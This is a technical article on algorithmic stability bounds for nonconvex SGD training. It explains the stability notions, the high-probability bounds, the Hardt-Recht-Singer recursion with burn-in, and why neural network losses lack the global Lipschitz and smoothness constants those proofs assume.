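# Algorithmic stability bounds for nonconvex training: why the proofs use global Lipschitz constants and what can replace them

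## What a stability bound says and which notion of stability to choose

Algorithmic stability measures how much a trained model changes when one example in its training data changes. Learning theorists use it to bound the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The idea dates from the late 1970s, when Rogers, Devroye and Wagner used it to analyse nearest-neighbour classifiers and similar local rules. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned it into a general method. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied the method to stochastic gradient descent, the procedure behind most neural network training. Their proof uses two constants that must hold everywhere in parameter space, and researchers have since often tried to weaken or replace them.

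### Losses, gaps and gradient steps

A model's parameters are a vector w of adjustable numbers. A loss function f(w; z) scores the model on an example z, and lower is better. The training set S consists of n examples z₁, …, zₙ drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The training loss of w is the average of f(w; zᵢ) over S, and the expected loss is the average of f(w; z) over new draws z from the same distribution.

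A training procedure A returns parameters A(S) when run on the training set S. The generalisation gap is the expected loss of A(S) minus its training loss. This gap would average to zero over training sets if the parameters were fixed in advance, but it usually does not for A(S), because the training loss is computed on the same examples that were used to choose the parameters.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from some w₀ and repeats one move. At step t it picks one of the n examples, either at random or by working through a random shuffle, and computes the gradient ∇f, the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. It then steps the other way:

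wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ ∇f(wₜ; z)

Here z is the chosen example and αₜ is the step size. After T steps the procedure stops.

A loss is convex in w if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Squared error for a linear model is convex, but the loss of a neural network generally is not. It can have several valleys separated by ridges, and gradient steps can push two nearby parameter vectors on opposite sides of a ridge further apart. This is the basic difficulty for stability, which requires two nearly identical training runs to stay close.

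The first constant, L, bounds the size of gradients: ‖∇f(w; z)‖ ≤ L, so moving the parameters by a distance d changes the loss by at most L·d. The second, the smoothness constant β, bounds how fast gradients change: ‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(v; z)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖. Both are suprema over all parameter vectors and all examples, including parameters that no training run would visit. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) gives linear regression as a cautionary example. The loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² has gradient (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x, which grows without limit as w grows, so L is infinite unless w is bounded. But β is the largest value of ‖x‖², which is finite for bounded inputs.

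Notation and sign conventions differ between the papers. Lei and Ying write G for the L used here and L for β. Bousquet and Elisseeff write m for n and use β for stability itself. Hardt and colleagues define the gap with the opposite sign.

### Why stability bounds the gap

A stability bound has to cover only the models that the training algorithm produces, so it can be much smaller than a bound on the gap that holds for every parameter vector in the model class. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) points to convex problems in d dimensions where some minimisers of the training loss have a gap √d times larger than the bound that stability gives for gradient methods.

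Call two training sets of n examples twin datasets if they differ in exactly one example. A procedure has uniform stability γ if, for all twin datasets S and S′ and every test example z,

E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ γ

The expectation is only over the procedure's own randomness, such as the order in which SGD picks examples, and everything else is worst case. Bousquet and Elisseeff's original definition removes an example instead of replacing it. A replacement amounts to two removals, so their constant doubles in the replacement version.

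The proof that γ bounds the expected gap takes three steps.

1. Draw a fresh example zᵢ′ and let Sⁱ be the training set S with zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ. Since zᵢ′ played no part in training on S, the expected loss of A(S) equals the average of f(A(S); zᵢ′).
2. The training loss is an average of terms f(A(S); zᵢ), each of which tests a model on an example from its own training set. The term f(A(Sⁱ); zᵢ′) does the same. All the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping the names zᵢ and zᵢ′ changes nothing, and the two terms have the same average.
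3. Subtract:

expected gap = (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S); zᵢ′) − f(A(Sⁱ); zᵢ′)]

Each term compares models trained on twin datasets at a single test example, so it and the average are at most γ. Swapping the twin datasets shows that the average is also at least −γ.

The last display is an identity, so the argument is exact until it replaces each term by the worst case. The argument also doesn't use convexity, L or β. These are used only to show that a particular procedure, such as SGD, has a small γ. A small γ isn't enough to make a procedure useful, since a procedure that ignores its data has γ = 0 but learns nothing.

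### Uniform, on-average or on-average model stability

A small learning problem shows how much the choice of stability notion can matter. Suppose each example z is a number between 0 and 1, the model is a single number w with loss ½(w − z)², and training returns the mean of the n examples. Replacing one example changes both the mean and the loss at any test point by at most 1/n, so the uniform stability is 1/n, up to a negligible correction. If the examples have variance σ², the expected generalization gap is exactly σ²/n. With n = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, uniform stability gives a bound of 0.001, while the actual gap is 0.00001.

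The hundredfold loss comes from the supremum over datasets. Uniform stability has to cover a training set of zeros tested on a one, however rarely the distribution produces that combination. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, similarly note that a uniform stability bound for SGD must hold for the worst data distribution and the worst starting point, so it cannot be tighter when the starting point is good.

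Uniform stability has a further problem with classification. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and training is deterministic, γ can only be 0 or 1, and it is 1 for any procedure whose predictions ever change with the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the classifier's output becomes more confidently correct. A bound on test error has to use a substitute loss like this one.

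On-average stability still measures the change in loss, but averages it over datasets drawn from the data distribution. Kuzborskij and Lampert's version averages f(A(S); z) − f(A(Sⁱ); z) over the draw of S and z, where z is also the replacement example, and takes the largest value over the position i. For a procedure that treats all positions alike, this is exactly the expected gap, by the identity above, so the definition alone does not make the gap easier to compute. In the toy problem it equals σ²/n. The definition is useful because one can follow SGD on twin datasets and average over the data along the way, which lets the final bound depend on the distribution and the starting point. Kuzborskij and Lampert obtain a nonconvex bound that improves when the loss surface around the starting point is flat and the loss there is low. These properties depend on an unknown distribution, so the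 user has to estimate them from data. The proof still assumes finite global L and β.

On-average model stability, which Lei and Ying introduced, measures the distance between the trained parameters instead of the change in loss. It comes in a plain and a squared form:

- The plain form averages ‖A(S) − A(Sⁱ)‖ over datasets and positions. If the average is ε, the expected gap is at most L·ε, so L is still there.
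- The squared form averages ‖A(S) − A(Sⁱ)‖² and calls the result ε². For a non-negative loss with smoothness constant β, the expected gap is at most βε²/2 + ε√(2β × expected training loss).

The squared form does not contain L. A β-smooth non-negative loss has small gradients wherever the loss is small (the self-bounding property), so the training loss can replace the gradient bound. If training reduces the loss to order 1/n, the gap bound falls from order ε to order ε² + ε/√n. In the toy problem, where L = β = 1, the plain form bounds the gap by at most 0.00014, and the squared form bounds it by 0.000014, which is within a factor of 1.5 of the true gap.

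The squared form still needs a global β. Distance in parameter space can also exaggerate instability. In a network with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes no predictions, but the original and rescaled networks may be far apart. The squared form is still the natural place to start for a nonconvex run with no finite L, provided a statement about the average dataset is enough. If the statement has to hold for a particular dataset, with a small chance of failure, the strongest general theorems need uniform stability.

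### From the average dataset to the one in hand

The results so far concern the expected gap, averaged over all possible training sets. A bound γ on that average allows large positive gaps on some datasets if negative gaps on others cancel them. Because the gap can be negative, Markov's inequality cannot turn a small average into a small probability of a large gap. Feldman and Vondrák add that using an algorithm repeatedly, as is normal in practice, calls for a guarantee with a small failure probability. Below, p is that probability (most papers call it δ, but δₜ will be the distance between two training runs) and M is the largest possible loss.

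Some average notions of stability also give high-probability bounds, but these weaken quickly as the failure probability p falls. Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the mean of the squared gap using pointwise hypothesis stability h, the average absolute change in the loss at a training example when that example is removed. Chebyshev's inequality then gives, with probability 1 − p, a gap of at most √((M² + 12Mnh)/(2np)). With M = 1, n = 50,000 and h = 1/n, the bound is 0.11 at p = 0.01, but above 1, and therefore vacuous, at p = 0.0001. The on-average stability that Kuzborskij and Lampert use is weaker than pointwise hypothesis stability because it lets positive and negative changes cancel, and Feldman and Vondrák note that it gives no high-probability bound.

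Uniform stability does much better, because it limits what any one example can do to the gap on any dataset. Replacing an example changes the expected loss of the trained model by at most γ and the training loss by at most γ + M/n. The gap therefore moves by at most 2γ + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality says that a function of n independent inputs, none of which can move it by more than c, stays within c√(n ln(1/p)/2) above its mean with probability 1 − p. This gives Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, restated for replacement:

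gap ≤ γ + (2nγ + M) √(ln(1/p)/(2n))

The term with M is ordinary sampling error, which is present even for a model fixed in advance. The stability term is larger than γ, the bound in expectation, by a factor of order √n. This is harmless when γ is about 1/n, but making a procedure more stable usually worsens its fit. For example, taking smaller or fewer gradient steps lowers γ but leaves the training loss higher. For the convex problems that Feldman and Vondrák study, the best tradeoff has γ of about 1/√n, and at that value the 2002 bound no longer shrinks as n grows.

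It took until August 2026 to remove the extra factor completely. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, took the first step, and a year later they made the stability term linear in γ up to logarithms. Their 2019 proof alternately shrinks the range of the loss and the size of the dataset over roughly log n rounds, which leaves a factor of log n in the bound. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved the dependence on p and asked whether the log n factor was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it was unnecessary.

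The middle column below gives each stability term without constants. Every bound also has a sampling term of order M√(log(1/p)/n). The right-hand column gives the factor that multiplies γ with the theorems' constants included, for M = 1, n = 50,000 and p = 0.01.

| Bound | Stability term | Factor on γ |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ √(n log(1/p)) | 680 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(Mγ log(1/p)) | not linear in γ |
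| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n · log(n/p) | 19,300 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ log n · log(1/p) | 6,800 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | γ log(1/p) | 410 |

The right-hand column compares the bounds numerically. At 50,000 examples, the two 2019 bounds are far looser than the 2002 bound, and the newest, from 2026, improves on the 2002 bound by a factor of less than two. Below roughly 18,500 examples, at this failure probability, the 2002 bound has the smallest factor of the four linear bounds. At a million examples, its factor is about 3,000, while the 2026 bound's factor is still 410. If γ is 1/√n, even the 2026 bound is vacuous until n reaches roughly 180,000. The 2026 rate is the best one to cite for asymptotic statements, but at moderate n it is worth computing both the 2002 and 2026 bounds.

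The rate cannot improve further without new assumptions. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that a gap of order γ + M/√n is unavoidable at constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extends this to small failure probabilities by constructing a learning problem in which the gap reaches the order of γ log(1/p) + M√(log(1/p)/n), capped at M, with probability at least p. The inputs contain exponentially many features, each randomly plus or minus one. The learner gives weight to a feature only if its sum over the training set is extremely high. Such a feature is positive on well over half the training examples by chance, so using it lowers the training loss but not the expected loss. Replacing one example changes each sum by at most two, which keeps the learner stable. This learner is artificial, and the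 construction does not show that SGD on a neural network behaves this way. It does show that a proof relying on a general stability theorem must use more about the optimiser or the data than γ and M to avoid the γ log(1/p) term.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) already refines the sampling term in this way. It replaces M with the standard deviation of the trained model's loss on new examples and adds a remainder of order M log(1/p)/n. A loss between 0 and M with expected value R has variance at most R(M − R), so when M = 1 and R = 0.01, the main part of the sampling error falls about tenfold.

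### Randomness in the training run

The theorems in the table apply to deterministic procedures, but SGD is random. The simplest remedy is to average the loss over SGD's random choices and treat the result as a deterministic function of the dataset. The uniform stability defined above is the stability of that average. The guarantee then holds with high probability over the dataset, but it applies to the loss averaged over runs, so a single run could be worse.

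Feldman and Vondrák also describe the alternative of fixing the random choices and requiring stability for nearly every fixed sequence. This works well for convex losses because an example can influence the result only through the steps that use it, and in a few passes over the data no example is used much more often than the others. For n steps of size 1/√n, they prove that the expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times log n · log²(n/p)/√n, with high probability over both the data and the run.

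Fixing the sequence loosens the bound much more for nonconvex losses. The standard analysis relies on burn-in, the steps before SGD first draws the example in which the twin datasets differ. The two runs are identical during burn-in, which is long on average. But once the sequence is fixed, the bound must cover every pair of twin datasets, including a pair that differs in the first example drawn and so has no burn-in.

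The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen uses an intermediate notion of stability. It requires only that the squared change in loss, averaged over the algorithm's random choices, be at most γ² for every pair of twin datasets and every test example. With high probability over the dataset, it bounds the root mean square of the gap over runs. The burn-in argument still works under this notion but gives a weaker bound. SGD draws the differing example within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n, and that event adds at most M·t₀/n to an average change in loss but up to M√(t₀/n) to a root mean square. With n = 50,000, t₀ = 500 and M = 1, these limits are 0.01 and 0.1.

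## Deriving the bound by following two training runs

Hardt and colleagues prove that SGD is stable by comparing training runs on two datasets that differ only in the example at position i. Both runs start from the same w₀ and make the same random draws, so if one run uses its 17th example at some step, the other does too. The proof can pair the runs this way because uniform stability compares two average losses, and the difference between two averages doesn't depend on how the runs are paired.

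Step t moves the parameters from wₜ₋₁ to wₜ with step size αₜ, for t = 1, …, T. The other run has parameters w′ₜ, and the distance between the two runs' parameters is δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖, which starts at δ₀ = 0. The loss at any test example differs between the trained models by at most L·δ_T, so bounding the average of δ_T also bounds uniform stability.

### The growth recursion

At each step one of two things happens.

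- With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD draws an example that the datasets share. Both runs then apply the same update to two different parameter vectors. If the update's expansiveness is ηₜ, then δₜ ≤ ηₜδₜ₋₁.
- With probability 1/n, SGD draws position i, and the runs follow gradients of different examples. Each gradient has norm at most L, so each run moves by at most αₜL, and δₜ ≤ δₜ₋₁ + 2αₜL.

If the shared update is contractive (ηₜ < 1), the factor ηₜ also multiplies δₜ₋₁ when the examples differ. The recursion holds for both shuffled data and independent draws, because position i has a 1/n chance of being drawn at any step under either scheme.

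The argument also extends to mini-batches, where each step averages the gradients of m examples. *Select without Fear* (2023) proves a version for any rule that picks batches independently of the data. A batch is m times as likely to contain the differing example, but that example has 1/m of the weight, so the average gain per step is still 2αₜL/n.

### How far one update spreads two points

The expansiveness of a gradient step depends on the curvature of the loss. For a one-dimensional loss ½λw², a step of size α multiplies w by 1 − αλ, so it multiplies the distance between any two points by |1 − αλ|. With α = 0.01, a curvature of λ = 10 shrinks distances by a tenth, and λ = −10 stretches them by a tenth. The general lemma has three cases.

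| Loss | Step size | Expansiveness |
|---|---|---|
| β-smooth | any | 1 + αβ |
| β-smooth and convex | at most 2/β | 1 |
| β-smooth and γ-strongly convex | at most 2/(β + γ) | 1 − αγ |

A loss is γ-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting (γ/2)‖w‖², which means that its curvature is at least γ in every direction.

In the nonconvex case, take two points v and w and let g = ∇f(v) − ∇f(w). The update turns v − w into v − w − αg, whose norm is at most ‖v − w‖ + α‖g‖. Smoothness gives ‖g‖ ≤ β‖v − w‖, so the distance between the points grows by a factor of at most 1 + αβ. This bound covers the worst case, in which the gradients push the two points directly apart.

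Convexity rules that out. A convex β-smooth loss satisfies ⟨g, v − w⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β, and expanding the square gives

‖v − w − αg‖² ≤ ‖v − w‖² − α(2/β − α)‖g‖²

The subtracted term is non-negative as long as α ≤ 2/β, so the points cannot move apart.

For strongly convex losses, Hardt and colleagues' lemma states the factor 1 − αβγ/(β + γ), but their theorem uses the sharper factor 1 − αγ. The theorem's factor is correct. It follows from ‖g‖ ≥ γ‖v − w‖ if one keeps a term in ‖g‖² that the lemma's proof discards.

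### Convex losses

With expansiveness 1, the distance grows only at steps that draw position i. For a fixed order of draws, δ_T is at most 2L times the sum of the step sizes at those steps. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use this run-by-run form: changing example i changes the loss by at most 2L² times the total step size spent on it. Each step counts towards exactly one example, so the average over all n examples is 2L²/n times the sum of all step sizes. Averaging over SGD's draws for a fixed i gives the same number, because each step has a 1/n chance of using i. This is Theorem 3.8:

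γ_stab ≤ (2L²/n) Σₜ αₜ, provided every αₜ ≤ 2/β

Here γ_stab is the uniform stability, which was γ in the previous section, and γ now stands for strong convexity. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that the dependence on n and the step sizes cannot be improved.

With L = 1, n = 50,000 and a constant step of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass over the data and 0.2 after ten. With L = 10, it is 2 after one pass, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. L is squared in the bound because the proof uses it twice, to bound the updates and to turn the final distance into a difference in loss. Returning the average of the parameters over all steps instead of the final parameters halves the bound, because a difference that arises late affects only a few of the averaged vectors.

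β does not appear in the bound and only limits the step size. But the proof still needs smoothness, because two points on either side of a kink in a convex loss can jump past each other and land further apart. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) bounds the distance in this case. For up to one pass over shuffled data, it is at most √2·L·((T − 1)/n)·√(Σₜ αₜ²). With the numbers above and one full pass, that is 3.2, compared with 0.02 for a smooth loss. Some of this loss is unavoidable: for full-batch gradient descent on nonsmooth convex losses in high dimension, there is a lower bound of order αLT/n + αL√T, and its second part does not shrink as n grows.

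Rounding can also make the update expansive. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) studies SGD that rounds its parameters to fixed-point numbers after each step. With more than one parameter, this expansion can occur even if the loss is convex and smooth, and the instability can grow with T² within the first pass. Theorem 3.8 therefore relies on exact arithmetic as well as on the shape of the loss.

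### Strongly convex losses

Here each step shrinks the existing distance by the factor 1 − αγ before adding an average of 2αL/n. With a constant step α ≤ 1/β, the average distance therefore levels off at 2L/(γn), where the shrinkage balances the gain. Multiplying by L gives Theorem 3.9:

γ_stab ≤ 2L²/(γn)

The bound no longer depends on the number of steps. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, it is 0.0004.

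This theorem cannot use a global L, because the gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit far from its minimum. Hardt and colleagues take L over a bounded convex set and project the parameters back into the set after every step. The projection never increases the distance between two points, so the recursion still holds. If the strong convexity comes from a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² added to a non-negative loss that equals 1 at w = 0, a ball of radius √(2/μ) around the origin is large enough to contain the minimiser of the training loss. For μ = 0.01 the radius is about 14. One of the three theorems therefore already used a local L in 2016, and the projection kept the parameters in the region where it held.

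### Nonconvex losses and burn-in

Without convexity, later steps amplify every difference that an earlier step introduces. Unrolling the recursion gives

δ_T ≤ Σ 2αₜL · (1 + αₜ₊₁β)(1 + αₜ₊₂β)…(1 + α_Tβ)

where the sum runs over the steps t that draw position i. Theorem 3.12 assumes step sizes that never increase and satisfy αₜ ≤ c/t for some constant c. Write q = βc. Since 1 + x ≤ eˣ, and since 1/(t+1) + … + 1/T ≤ ln(T/t), the product is at most (T/t)^q. With q = 1 and T = 500,000, the bound allows a difference from step 1 to grow 500,000-fold, and one from step 50,000 to grow tenfold.

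Early draws of position i contribute nearly all of the calculated distance between the two runs, but they are rare. The burn-in lemma uses this by choosing a cutoff t₀ and treating runs that draw position i by step t₀ separately from runs that don't.

1. Some runs draw position i within the first t₀ steps, which has probability at most t₀/n. For these the proof ignores the distance and bounds the difference in loss by M, the largest possible loss, assuming that the loss is never negative.
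2. In all other runs, δ is still zero at step t₀. Only draws after t₀ count, and each of those steps has at most a 1/n chance of being such a draw. The contribution to the average distance is at most (1/n) Σ 2(c/t)L(T/t)^q, summed over t from t₀ + 1 to T. Comparing the sum with an integral bounds this by (2L/(βn))(T/t₀)^q.

Multiplying the distance by L and adding the two parts gives

γ_stab ≤ M·t₀/n + (2L²/(βn)) (T/t₀)^q

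A later cutoff raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at t₀ = (2cL²T^q/M)^(1/(q+1)), where the second term equals the first divided by q. For M = 1 the result is

γ_stab ≤ (1 + 1/q) · (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1)) / n

Hardt and colleagues' version has n − 1 in place of n because they handle the factors 1 − 1/n slightly differently. The cutoff must be a whole number, but rounding it changes little, and if it exceeds n the bound is vacuous.

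Suppose L = 1, β = 10, c = 0.1 and n = 50,000, and SGD makes ten passes, so T = 500,000. Then q = 1, the best cutoff is √(0.2 × 500,000) ≈ 316 steps, and the bound is 2 × 316/50,000 ≈ 0.013. Without burn-in, the same recursion gives a bound of 3.3. More generally, burn-in slows the bound's growth from T^q to T^(q/(q+1)), so the bound can stay below 1 until T is of order n^(1+1/q).

Larger batches shorten the burn-in, since with batches of size m the chance that training has used the differing example by step t₀ is at most m·t₀/n. Minimising over the cutoff t₀ again replaces T with mT, the total number of examples processed, as long as the best cutoff is at least one step. Full-batch gradient descent has no burn-in because every step uses every example. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on nonconvex losses.

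The bound also depends on the choice of c. If β is 100 instead of 10 and c stays at 0.1, then q = 10 and the bound after ten passes is 2.9. Cutting c to 0.01 brings q back to 1 and the bound down to 0.004. A conference reviewer of Hardt and colleagues' paper remarked that c is a free parameter and should be tuned. (The reviewers call the nonconvex result Theorem 3.8, but the full version gives that number to the convex theorem, so citations can be ambiguous.) *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) states the nonconvex bound for c = 1, writing M for the L used here, L for β and K for T. At β = 10, the exponent of T is then 10/11, so the bound grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

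Zhang and colleagues derive a smaller bound for shuffled data, 2L²Tᵃ/n¹⁺ᵃ with steps of a/(βt), by averaging over the step at which SGD first draws the differing example. The bound should not be used, because the proof contains an error. It fixes the step of the first draw but still multiplies the distance added between the runs at that step by 1/n, the probability of drawing the example, when that probability is now 1.

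A one-parameter model shows the error. Let L = β = 1, a = ½, w₀ = 0 and n = 1,000,000. The shared examples all have gradient −w for |w| ≤ 1, −1 for w > 1 and +1 for w < −1. The differing example has gradient +1 in one dataset and −1 in the other. If SGD draws the differing example within the first 50 steps, the two runs are at least 2 apart after one pass. This case alone contributes 2 × 50/1,000,000 = 0.0001 to the expected difference in loss on that example, but the formula's bound is only 0.000002.

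### Why the steps have to shrink like 1/t

The product of the factors 1 + αₜβ is roughly exp(β Σₜ αₜ). Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain the 1/t schedule from this formula: for the product to grow only polynomially in T, the step sizes must add up to something of order log T, and steps of c/t do. The alternatives are far worse. With β = 10 and T = 500,000, the product that multiplies a difference from step 1 is

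- 250,000 for steps of 0.1/t
- about 10^610 for steps of 0.1/√t
- more than 10^20,000 for a constant step of 0.01.

The argument limits the sum of the step sizes, not their order. A constant step of c·ln(T)/T would also keep the product polynomial, but for c = 0.1 and T = 500,000 that step is only 0.0000026. The 1/t schedule takes its large steps early, when the twin runs are probably still identical.

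For an ordinary constant step α, summing the recursion gives

γ_stab ≤ (2L²/(βn)) ((1 + αβ)^T − 1)

Zhang and colleagues note that Hardt and colleagues' technique leads to an exponential bound of this kind, though the 2016 paper does not derive it. *Stability and Generalization of Push-Sum Based Decentralized Optimization over Directed Graphs* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds the same exponential factor when many machines train together over a network, and polynomial growth when the step sizes shrink like 1/t. With α = 0.01, β = 10, L = 1 and n = 50,000, the exponential bound exceeds 1 after 131 steps, far short of one pass through the data.

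For constant steps on a nonconvex loss, burn-in also helps, but only slightly. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the best cutoff with these numbers is about 42 steps before the end of training, and the bound becomes roughly (T − 31)/n. This is hardly better than the trivial bound T/n, which comes from setting t₀ = T, needs neither L nor β, and reflects only the chance that SGD has seen the example. As Ma and colleagues point out, a bound of this type is useful only while T is much smaller than n.

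The 1/t schedule avoids this by nearly stopping the training. The parameters can travel at most L Σₜ αₜ, which is 1.4 in the example with c = 0.1 and ten passes. The last nine passes together add at most 0.23. Another conference reviewer objected that practitioners do not use such small steps. When Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, training converged faster and reached higher accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t.

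### Where the proof uses each constant

Each constant matters only at particular points in parameter space.

| Part of the proof | Constant | Where it has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Update on the differing example | L | At each run's current parameters, for its own version of the example |
| Update on a shared example | β | Between the two runs' current parameters, for the example drawn |
| Turning distance into loss | L | On the line between the two trained models, for every test example |
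| Draws during burn-in | M | At the two trained models, for every test example |

All of these points lie on one of the two runs or on a line between them. The proof still uses global constants because uniform stability covers every pair of twin datasets, and the argument doesn't restrict where their runs go. Measuring gradients and curvature along one actual run isn't enough, because the bound also needs the constants along the twin run, which nobody has carried out, and on the line between the final models, which may contain points that neither run visits.

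The table also shows that L² is the product of two different bounds, one on the size of the gradients used in training and one on how fast the loss changes around the finished model. Clipping gradients during training caps the first but does not change the second.

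## Checking whether the loss has global constants

A stability bound that uses L and β requires a loss for which both constants exist. Both are suprema over all parameter vectors, so L doesn't exist if the gradient norm grows without limit along even one sequence of vectors. For a twice continuously differentiable loss, β can be checked using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss at a point. A finite β exists exactly when the absolute values of these curvatures are bounded over the whole parameter space, and the smallest valid β is their supremum.

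Some losses have both a global Lipschitz constant L and a global smoothness constant β. Logistic regression, for example, uses the loss ln(1 + e^(−y⟨w, x⟩)), where the label y is 1 or −1. The gradient norm of this loss is at most ‖x‖ and its curvature at most ‖x‖²/4, so both constants exist when the inputs are bounded. Linear regression with unrestricted weights has a global β but no global L. A network with two or more layers of trainable weights generally has neither, because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

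### Two weights and one example

The smallest such network multiplies its input by b and the result by a. With one training example, whose input and label are both 1, half the squared error is

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The gradient is (ab − 1)·(b, a). The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal. On the line a = b = s, the gradient norm is √2·|s|·|s² − 1|, and the curvature is 3s² − 1 along the line and 1 − s² perpendicular to it.

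| s | Gradient norm | Curvature along the line | Curvature across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 11 | −3 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 299 | −99 |
| 100 | 1,414,000 | 29,999 | −9,999 |

The gradient grows like s³ and the curvature like s², so this loss has no global Lipschitz constant L or smoothness constant β. The negative curvature also makes it nonconvex.

Considering only parameters with low loss doesn't produce a β either. Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, with curvatures 0 and a² + 1/a². At a = 100 and b = 0.01, the loss and gradient are both zero, but the larger curvature is about 10,000. Near that point, a gradient step with step size 0.01 multiplies small distances in the steep direction by about 99.

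### Depth, kinks and cross-entropy

With D layers of one weight each, the loss is half the squared difference between the product of the weights and 1. If all the weights equal s, the gradient norm is √D·s^(D−1)·|s^D − 1| and the largest curvature is (2D − 1)s^(2D−2) − (D − 1)s^(D−2). Each extra layer raises the leading power of s in both expressions by two. In a ten-layer network with every weight equal to 2, the gradient norm is about 1.7 million and the largest curvature is about 5 million.

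*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves an upper bound with the same exponent for networks of any width. The gradient of the network's output changes between two parameter vectors by at most the distance between them times a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in both their norms. The paper then extends this result to the loss, and the step size that guarantees a decrease depends on the current parameter norms and the current loss. The proof covers smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus.

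A shorter argument works for ReLU networks without biases because they are homogeneous. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^H, where H is the number of layers if none of them normalises its weights. Differentiating shows that the gradient of the output is multiplied by c^(H−1). If H is at least 2 and the gradient is nonzero at even one point, the gradients are therefore unbounded. Ma and colleagues work with homogeneous networks and evaluate the loss on the unit sphere of weights, so the loss depends only on the direction of the weights.

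With ReLU, the loss can also lack a finite β even when the weights are small. Put a ReLU between the two layers of the small example, so that the loss is ½(a·max(b, 0) − 1)². With a = 1, the slope in b is 0 for negative b and jumps to −1 just above zero. Between b = −0.001 and b = 0.001, the gradient changes by about 1 over a distance of 0.002, so β must be at least about 500. Halving the distance doubles the required β, so no β works on any region that contains such a kink. Ma and colleagues assume only approximate smoothness for this reason.

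With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, checking the gradient along only one line can be misleading. For the two-weight network with a correct label of 1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−ab)). Along a = b = s, the gradient vanishes as the network's prediction becomes confident and correct, so checking only this line could suggest that L exists. But along a = s, b = −s, where the prediction becomes confident and wrong, the gradient norm approaches √2·s. At a = 0, b = s, the gradient norm is s/2 and the curvature is at least s²/4, so for s = 10 the norm is 5 and the curvature is at least 25. With D layers, cross-entropy lowers the power of s in the gradient from 2D − 1 to D − 1, but the power in the curvature is still 2D − 2.

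### Sensitivity to weights, inputs and outputs

Papers use "Lipschitz constant" for several different quantities, and readers can easily mistake a finite value of one of them for a finite L. For the network abx with the same cross-entropy loss, the middle column below lists limits on how fast the loss can change.

| What changes | Limit on the rate of change | Finite over all weights? |
|---|---|---|
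| The output abx | 1 | Yes |
| The input x, with the weights fixed | Absolute value of ab | No, but finite for each trained network |
| The weights a and b, with x = 1 | √(a² + b²) | No |

Stability bounds need the constant for changes in the weights (last row), while work on robustness to altered inputs usually uses the constant for changes in the inputs (middle row). At a = 100 and b = 0.01, the limit for inputs is 1 and the limit for weights is 100, so keeping the product of the layers small doesn't control L. Statements that a loss function is smooth often refer to smoothness in the output (top row). Mu and Klabjan assume only this kind, which squared error satisfies with constant 2 and binary cross-entropy with constant ¼. Neither constant is the β in the stability proof, which measures smoothness in the weights.

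### General results on the missing constants

The same gap affects the theory of optimisation. A classical theorem guarantees that the gradient goes to zero under gradient descent if the loss is bounded below, a global β exists and the constant step size is below 2/β. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, points out that neural network losses have no such β and finds no simple repair. Step sizes based on the curvature at the current point can shrink so fast that the proof fails. A β that holds inside a ball helps only if the run stays in the ball, which is hard to prove for a general nonconvex loss. A penalty on the weights that rules out divergence may have to be a polynomial of degree 2D for squared error, which is impractical. Sun suggests that practitioners assume bounded parameters and check this after training. Checking one run may be enough to discuss its convergence, but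 it doesn't cover the second run that a stability analysis compares it with.

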